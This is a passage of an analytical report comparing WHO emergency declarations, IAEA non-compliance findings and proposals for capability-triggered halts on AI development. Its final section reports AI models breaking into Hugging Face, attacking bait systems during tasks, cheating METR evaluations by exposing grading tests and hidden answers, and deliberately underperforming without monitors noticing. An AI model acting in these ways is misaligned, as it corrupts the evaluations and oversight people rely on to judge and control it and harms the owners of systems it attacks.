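These numbers show how little a declaration can do if the people who must act on it lack money or safe access. The early declaration may still have helped, but nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone without it. The decision came quickly after detection, but Tedros acknowledged that the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it.

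### Early and late decisions

Earlier Directors-General, and Tedros himself, had often taken much longer.

| Outbreak | Announced | Earlier decisions not to declare | PHEIC declared | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | None | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | October 2018, April and June 2019 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
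| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 15 May 2026 | None | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

In 2014 the Emergency Committee on Ebola did not meet until August, although Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had called the West African epidemic out of control in June. By the time the WHO declared an emergency, officials had counted about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. Emails that the Associated Press later obtained showed senior WHO staff worrying in June that a declaration might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, accepted that the epidemic had overwhelmed the WHO. The reforms that followed included a contingency fund for emergencies, which supplied $3.9 million in the first days of the 2026 response.

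The Congo outbreak of 2018 to 2020 is a clearer case of disagreement about the criteria, because the committee met three times and advised against a PHEIC each time. The third meeting was on 14 June 2019, days after a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died of Ebola in Uganda. According to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*, the committee called the outbreak an emergency for the Congo and the region but found that it did not meet all the criteria. The committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration would achieve little and might do considerable harm. Members feared that other countries would close their borders. Fear of border closures can also discourage governments from reporting outbreaks.

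The committee treated the risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason not to declare, which fits poorly with the IHR, because Annex 2 lists a significant risk of such restrictions as a reason to notify the WHO. Tedros declared a PHEIC a month later, after a case had appeared in Goma, a city of around two million people on the Rwandan border. In 2026, by comparison, two infected travellers in Uganda were enough to establish international spread. Part of the difference may be that health workers in 2019 had an effective experimental vaccine, while none existed for the Bundibugyo virus.

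With COVID-19 the delay was a week. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly, with several members thinking it too early for a measure as "restrictive and binary" as a PHEIC. When it met again on 30 January, confirmed cases had grown from under 600 to almost 8,000, and Tedros declared the emergency that day. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, found in 2021 that he could have declared it at the first meeting. Tedros has often replied that on 30 January there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China, so governments still had time to act. The panel largely agreed with him about what followed the declaration, and criticised many governments for waiting through February, which probably did more damage than the week's delay in declaring the emergency.

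In July 2022 the committee on mpox was divided again, with nine members against a PHEIC and six in favour. Those against pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and remained largely confined to men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. This time Tedros did not wait for them to agree and declared a PHEIC on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

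The relevant parts of Article 12 did not change between 2020 and 2022. Tedros waited for a divided committee in 2020, overrode one in 2022, and acted before the committee had met in 2026. He seems to have learned from criticism of earlier delays, but this means the system's speed depends heavily on one person. His term ends in August 2027, and his successor could return to waiting for consensus without breaking any rule.

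Fear of false alarms may also explain some of the earlier hesitation. The first PHEIC, in April 2009, concerned a new strain of H1N1 influenza that turned out to be milder than many had feared. By then, governments had bought large stocks of vaccine, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. A review committee later found no evidence of wrongdoing, though it criticised the WHO's communication.

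### What critics want changed

In the fullest study of the committees' reasoning, published in *BMJ Global Health* in 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues examined 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks to see which legal criteria each one relied on. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to say which ones an outbreak had met. Public statements may leave out much of what members discussed, so the study is better evidence that committees explained their decisions poorly than that they made poor decisions. Even so, governments cannot easily work out from recent declarations what would lead to the next PHEIC.

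The WHO has become more open since 2009, when it kept the names of its influenza committee secret until the pandemic was over. It said it wanted to protect members from outside pressure, but the secrecy added to suspicions about their links to vaccine makers. It now publishes the names and a statement after each meeting. In WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the resolution that adopted the 2024 changes, member states also asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions and to review it with them regularly. A published method could make decisions more consistent if the Director-General follows it when time is short.

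Another common complaint, which Lundgren and colleagues cite along with the one about opaque procedure, is that a PHEIC is all or nothing. A committee that sees a serious regional outbreak must either call it a global emergency or say that it is not one, which may sound reassuring. The COVID-19 committee asked for an intermediate level in January 2020, and the 2016 review of the West African epidemic had also called for one. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, states considered an "early action alert" for events below the level of a PHEIC but rejected it.

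The pandemic emergency therefore adds a level above the PHEIC, although most of the trouble had been with events that were not yet clearly a PHEIC. It may even weaken the PHEIC as a warning. Health Policy Watch already describes a PHEIC as the WHO's "second-highest" alert, whereas in 2024 it was the highest. The recommendations of May 2026 address the complaint better, because under a single declaration the WHO asked much of two countries, less of their neighbours and little of everyone else.

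The WHO can do little to strengthen its recommendations, since its members chose to keep them voluntary. During the West African epidemic it advised against general travel bans, but Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later found that nearly a third of the countries they studied had imposed restrictions beyond its advice. Other critics accuse the WHO of having too much power. It replies that governments keep control of their own health policies. Article 3 of the IHR affirms their sovereign right to legislate, and the Pandemic Agreement states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

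The IHR contain binding duties, and a government that conceals an outbreak violates Article 6. But they don't assign any official or committee to decide whether a government has committed a violation. The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger compliance mechanism in the 2024 amendments, but the members agreed on a committee of states that can discuss problems and offer help. The Director-General has to rely mainly on persuasion. His declaration of 17 May 2026 thanked the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries. Public thanks are among the few rewards he can offer a government for reporting promptly.

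## How the International Atomic Energy Agency finds non-compliance

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in violation, which no one can do under the IHR. Its 35 member states decide most questions by a simple majority of those voting for or against. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six states that the Board had found in non-compliance by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Board found Iran in non-compliance again in 2025.

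### What a state promises

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members to accept IAEA safeguards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. The state agrees to declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use, keep accounts of it, admit inspectors, and divert none of it to weapons.

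The state may still run reactors and enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 4% for most power reactors and 90% for weapons. The state can enrich uranium to any level without breaching the safeguards agreement, provided that it declares the material and uses it peacefully.

The IAEA has to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. For many years it concentrated on correctness, checking that declared material was where the state said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme. The Board then concluded that existing agreements entitled the agency to look for material a state had not declared. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol,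 which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

### What inspectors measure

Inspectors start from the state's accounts. For each plant and period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales could be slightly wrong. A large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be out by 80 kg from measurement error alone.

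The IAEA judges how serious a gap is using a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). The 80 kg error therefore equals ten significant quantities. The unit also determines how often inspectors visit. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

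Before the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi estimated that it was enough for as many as ten bombs, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

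A significant quantity is a planning figure, not a legal limit. A state may lawfully hold dozens of significant quantities under safeguards, but it breaks its agreement if it diverts even a small fraction of one to a weapon.

Inspectors also use seals, cameras, and swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. Grossi told the Security Council that in 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, visited over 1,400 sites, and drew conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

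### Article XII.C of the Statute

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a problem:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

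The Board can take the last three steps in sequence or all at once, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department. The Board may also suspend or end the IAEA's technical assistance if the state does not correct its non-compliance, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023).

In the template for a violation finding, P is the state, D is the safeguards agreement, and Z is a return to compliance. Z does not include a halt. The Board can tell a state to admit inspectors, but Article XII.C gives the Board no power to order a halt to uranium enrichment or impose sanctions. Only the Security Council can do either without the state's consent, and any permanent member can veto the decision.

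The Statute says inspectors determine whether a state is complying, but in practice the Board now does this. In 2003 the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, decided that it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, approves because the staff can then keep their reputation for neutrality while governments take responsibility for the accusation. At the WHO, by contrast, one official decides without a vote by governments.

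Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides a second route to the Security Council. It requires the IAEA to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence that arises from the agency's work. No one needs to have broken a rule, so this route is closer to a hazard declaration. The Board has used it against Iran, but only alongside a finding of non-compliance.

### When the agency cannot verify

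Carlson explains that the diplomats who drafted INFCIRC/153 foresaw that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, and tried to avoid a standard of proof the agency could never meet. Inspectors look for diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so they do not have to show what a state meant to do with missing material. Under paragraph 18, the Board can require a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification.

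Paragraph 19 separately allows the Board to report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion.

The Board does not have to show that the state diverted nuclear material, only that inspectors cannot rule it out. The agency can often be certain of that, because it knows which sites its inspectors have not entered and which questions the state has not answered.

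The state has some protection, because the Board must take into account how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson adds that international fact-finders usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so the Board should infer diversion from unexplained activity only if it thinks diversion is more likely than not. But he thinks a state's complete refusal to cooperate is sufficient ground for finding non-compliance, whatever the state may be hiding.

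The difficulty with paragraph 19 is that inspectors may be unable to verify for reasons that are not the state's fault. INFCIRC/153 addresses one such case by requiring the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to work if a site is temporarily unsafe. No state had invoked that provision when Carlson wrote, and its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of a country whose nuclear sites were being bombed.

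### Similar failures, different findings

No treaty or IAEA rule defines "non-compliance", and the word does not appear in the NPT or INFCIRC/153. Carlson takes it to mean a material breach, a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. But the Board has not always called it non-compliance when a state failed to declare nuclear material, even though that breaks a central promise.

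| State | What came to light | How the state responded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme | Concealed equipment from inspectors | Non-compliance |
| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium samples that did not match its declaration | Refused a special inspection of two sites | Non-compliance |
| Syria, 2011 | A bombed building that was "very likely" an undeclared reactor | Denied it and stopped cooperating over the site | Non-compliance |
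| South Korea, 2004 | Small-scale enrichment and plutonium experiments | Admitted them and cooperated | Concern, but no finding |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | Undeclared material and experiments | Gave explanations and cooperated | Concern, but no finding |

The Syrian case shows that the Board will act without certainty. Israel had destroyed the building in 2007 and Syria had cleared the site, so the agency could say only what the building had probably been. The Board acted on that assessment almost four years after the building was destroyed.

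Carlson defends the leniency towards South Korea and Egypt. A failure to declare material creates a presumption that the state may be hiding something, and the state then has to satisfy the agency that it is not. Carlson thinks both states did this. He attributes their failures to poor training, weak regulators and a careless attitude to safeguards, and says the Board could be satisfied that neither state was diverting material. The amounts were also tiny. South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 g of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity.

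South Korean scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium to as much as 77%, and neither South Korea nor Egypt had reported its experiments when it should have. The Board did not find either country in non-compliance, which Goldschmidt has criticised as a bad precedent. Both countries were on good terms with the United States, unlike Iraq, North Korea and Syria, which the Board did find in non-compliance. Cooperation does not fully explain the difference, since Romania and Libya disclosed their own violations and the Board still found them in non-compliance.

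There are too few cases to tell whether politics or the facts mattered more. The states that escaped a finding had done less and cooperated more, but they also had more influential allies. Either way, the lack of a stated test makes it hard for a government to predict how the Board will treat it.

### Whether the Board has a choice

The Board could have discretion over whether to find non-compliance and whether to report a finding to the Security Council.

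Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while under INFCIRC/153 it "may" report if it cannot verify that there has been no diversion. Carlson argues that the drafters used "may" to extend the Board's powers, so that it could go to the Security Council even without proof of a violation. On his reading, the Board must still report any non-compliance it finds, though some governments might read "may" as permission to keep the matter within the Agency.

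His evidence is a 1984 history of the negotiations, written by American participants and checked by participants from other countries. The official records are not public, so nobody outside the agency can compare the history with them. Even so, his reading fits the Statute better, because a model agreement meant to put the Statute into effect is unlikely to have cancelled a duty the Statute imposes.

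If Carlson is right about reporting, the Board's discretion lies mainly in deciding whether to find non-compliance. A Board that does not want to send a case to the Security Council can avoid making that finding, as it did with South Korea and Egypt. Carlson would narrow this discretion by having the IAEA and its members agree on what "non-compliance" means.

Goldschmidt also wants clarity, because his proposal would attach consequences to the Board's finding. He proposes that the Security Council adopt general resolutions in advance, which would affect only states that break their undertakings. The Council would already have approved the consequences of a finding, so no permanent member could veto them during a crisis. Such a finding would be much closer to a trigger for a halt, but it would also be harder to obtain, since governments on the Board would know exactly what they were voting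 for.

Findlay thinks defining non-compliance would not help much. Every case so far has been different, and none has followed the simple course the Statute describes. In the hardest cases, a state's conduct looks suspicious but not damning, and he expects any definition to lead to new arguments over what the definition means. He would leave the Secretariat and the Board free to look for diplomatic solutions.

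Both sides have a point about the finding itself, but the Statute also sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council, and defining non-compliance would not fix that. The Board has used the lack of a deadline twice with Iran.

### Iran, 2002 to 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 the IAEA had described Iran's long series of failures to report nuclear material and activities. But France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran, and the Board put off a finding of non-compliance while the talks continued.

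Iran resumed work on uranium conversion, the stage before enrichment, in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but left the timing of the report to the Security Council for later. In January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and restarted enrichment research. The Board voted to report it on 4 February, 133 days after the finding. (Carlson dates the finding itself to 2006.)

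The Security Council, unlike the Board, could order Iran to suspend enrichment, and it did. When Iran refused, the Council adopted a series of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The violation finding had led to a halt order through a second body, but Iran kept enriching. Years later it accepted limits, first in an interim agreement in November 2013 and then in the 2015 nuclear deal, under which the Council suspended its earlier resolutions.

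### Iran since 2019

The second case began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. In 2025 Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, which had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. He could not say what had become of the material.

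On 12 June 2025 the Board reached three conclusions, set out in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025):

- Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion, which is the ground in paragraph 19.
- Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4.

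As in 2005, the Board postponed the report to the UN Security Council. Nineteen members voted in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), while China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran responded that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, DW reported.

The finding concerned old traces and poor cooperation, not the 60% uranium. That uranium worried governments most, but enriching it did not in itself break the safeguards agreement, because Iran had declared the stockpile and inspectors were still checking it. The Board could only note Grossi's "serious concern" about how fast the stockpile was growing.

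Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until its national security council was satisfied that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

The Board again put off its report to the Security Council in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. On 10 June 2026 it recalled its finding of non-compliance and repeated that it could not verify the absence of diversion, but still did not send the report, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but both resolutions date it to June 2025.

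The referral came on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Second finding | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Finding recalled, report withheld | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Second referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

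China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral. The Board asked Grossi to send its earlier resolutions and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and it again endorsed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

### The arguments over the referral

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution and presented it as a duty that the Board had neglected. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they call the report "mandatory" and list each occasion when the Board had given Iran more time, without any improvement in cooperation. The European Union took the same view. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, it called the referral a procedural step that the Statute requires.

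The four governments also relied on the fact that, between the June and September meetings, Iran had given the agency no information about any of its declared facilities or material, and no access to them. Iran had also not disclosed the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) adds that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from returning.

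Iran denies that it was ever in non-compliance. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the attacks for the circumstances that the Board treats as violations, and complained that the resolution did not mention the attacks. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that they had made safe access "materially impossible". Baghaei also pointed out that about a third of the Board had not supported the referral.

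The attacks cannot explain the finding of June 2025, because the Board made it the day before they began. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* draws the same distinction between the old dispute over uranium traces and the new one over bombed sites. Iran has a better case on the new dispute, because American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes in the week of the vote, and a country under attack has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. The IAEA acknowledged in a report of 13 November that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

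That defence has limits. Grossi told the Security Council that, apart from the Bushehr power plant, Iran was also withholding access to sites that nobody had attacked. In September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran was also using access as leverage in negotiations.

Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. According to Sada El-Balad's *روسيا ترفض مناقشة الملف النووي الإيراني بمجلس الأمن وتدعو لحل سياسي للأزمة*, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, also argued that the Security Council had finished with the Iranian file in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired. Western governments reply that the older sanctions resolutions had come back into force the month before. Either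 way, the Board's duty to report comes from the IAEA Statute and does not depend on the Council's agenda. The charge of politicisation is harder to dismiss, because the Board chose when to report and did so during a war in which one of the referral resolution's sponsors was fighting.

The referral has had little effect so far. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. They could not block a Security Council meeting on 27 October because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2. At the meeting, Iran's representative accused the Council of a "double standard" for its silence about the strikes. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes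 the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China would veto new sanctions.

When the Board met again in November, Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran had still not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

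## What crossing an AI capability threshold establishes

The uranium that most worried governments in Iran was uranium that Iran had declared, so the Board had to base its finding of June 2025 on other facts. An agreement to halt AI could run into the same difficulty, because proposals for one often run together three different facts:

- A system has a dangerous capability.
- A developer has done something forbidden, such as training a model with more computing power than the agreement allows.
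- A harmful incident has occurred.

An AI model can cross a capability threshold, a model can cause harm, and a developer can break a rule, each without the others happening. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although OpenAI had rated its hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical". Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the break-in. OpenAI broke no international limit by training either model, because none existed.

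A dangerous capability is grounds for declaring a hazard, while forbidden training is grounds for finding a violation. An incident such as the break-in could support either decision. But incidents alone are a poor trigger, because a weak model can cause harm if people use it carelessly, and a dangerous one may cause none for months.

A capability threshold doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do, what safeguards surround it or who can use it, so even a proven capability is not the same as danger. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, with nearby security systems as bait, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, was safer on this measure,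 though OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

### What the main proposals rely on

The oldest of the main proposals relies on capability. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for frontier developers in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have them, its developer pauses certain research and development.
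3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

This is a hazard declaration followed by something close to a field-wide halt. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which developers are held to the scheme by public pressure, an agreement among themselves, a shared auditor, or the law. The choice matters because, under public pressure alone, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model also decides whether to disclose it.

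Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a threshold for computing power (compute), usually measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A developer that crosses the threshold would come under oversight but would not have broken a rule.

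Compute is attractive as a first filter because it depends on expensive physical equipment that inspectors can count, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds proposed for international agreements vary ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Other proposals make the compute limit itself the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. To make cheating difficult, the coalition would prohibit anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.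 It would also restrict research into better training methods.

Since the ban applies from the start, it is closer to a cap than to a conditional halt. A developer that trains above the limit is in violation, whatever the resulting model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been at four times the limit.

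A compute limit weakens over time because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. If, for example, improved methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, then after two years a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A wasteful run of 2 × 10²⁴ would be a violation even if the model turned out mediocre. The parties can lower the limit as methods improve, and some researchers think they should review it every couple of months. The restrictions on research are meant to slow these improvements, but inspectors would find an idea much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

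Other thresholds concern AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's High and Critical capability levels, classes a model as Critical in this area if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If we ignore the different base years, a company whose research had become three times as fast would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed.

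Research speed also takes time to measure. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate, so by the time a body had waited for the measurement and acted, it would be dealing with a very different generation of models. Most of the evidence would be inside the company, so an outside body could see it only with the company's help or a right of access.

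None of these designs requires an incident to trigger a halt, but they differ in what someone must prove and who decides.

| Proposal | What has to be true | Who decides | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Pausing | A model has dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Hazard declaration |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A model above the compute threshold poses unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes | Hazard declaration |
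| Agreement of Scher and colleagues | A developer trained above 10²⁴ operations | A coalition led by the United States and China | Violation finding |
| Automated research thresholds | AI has sped up AI research by a set amount | The company itself | Hazard declaration |

### How much depends on the test

Designs that trigger a halt based on capability need tests that people trust. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally regard evaluation as an immature science. A small change in a question's wording can alter a score, and nobody can list in advance every capability that might be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

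The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that cannot answer biology questions will probably not help anyone build a weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. He would prefer tests that settle the matter for policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. An ambiguous result would lead to a halt under their rule, but probably not under Righetti's approach.

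An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how ambiguous a result can be. METR (2026) wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon. Evaluators do this by giving a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and estimating the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The evaluators tried three ways of scoring such attempts.

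| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

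Suppose an agreement had required a halt at 40 hours, about a working week, and had not mentioned cheating. If the deciding body used the central estimate, the standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol far below the threshold and the other two methods would put it above. OpenAI would presumably argue for the standard method. A rival government could point out that the model had produced the right answers.

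The result also depends on the standard of proof. If the body only had to decide whether the tests ruled out 40 hours, none of the three methods would let OpenAI continue by a clear margin, because even the lowest estimate's interval just reaches 40. If the whole interval had to lie above 40 hours, the 71-hour estimate would fall short because its interval starts at 13. The estimate of over 270 hours might meet that standard, but only by using the test where the test is least reliable.

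If we loosely read the interval of 5 to 40 hours as a probability statement, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true figure is above 40. If a 40-hour horizon were the hazard, that chance would exceed the 1% bar from the earlier illustration of C/(C + L). A cautious body might therefore order a halt even on the most reassuring of the three scores.

How to score the cheating depends on what the threshold is for. A model that steals the answer has not done the research, which matters if the worry is that AI will replace human researchers, but stealing the answer is the very capability to test for if the worry is that AI will escape its controls. The parties would have to settle the scoring when they write the threshold. They would also have to settle the exact instructions given to the model, which METR believes can affect how often it cheats.

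The evaluators instead relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates it lower still, below High. The evaluators' conclusion seems reasonable, but it is a judgement based partly on information from OpenAI, which also had to approve the published evaluation. METR says that this approval did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

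Low scores may become even harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. It did so in tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, which is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. But before accepting that a capability was absent, a deciding body would want to know how the evaluator had ruled out deliberate underperformance.

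### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026 is the nearest thing so far to a halt trigger in use. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help beyond a general goal:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems
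- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish

Crossing the threshold triggers OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

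| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | The same | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The same | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical level | Said its safeguards were good enough for release |
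| 3 September | The same | Released Astra |

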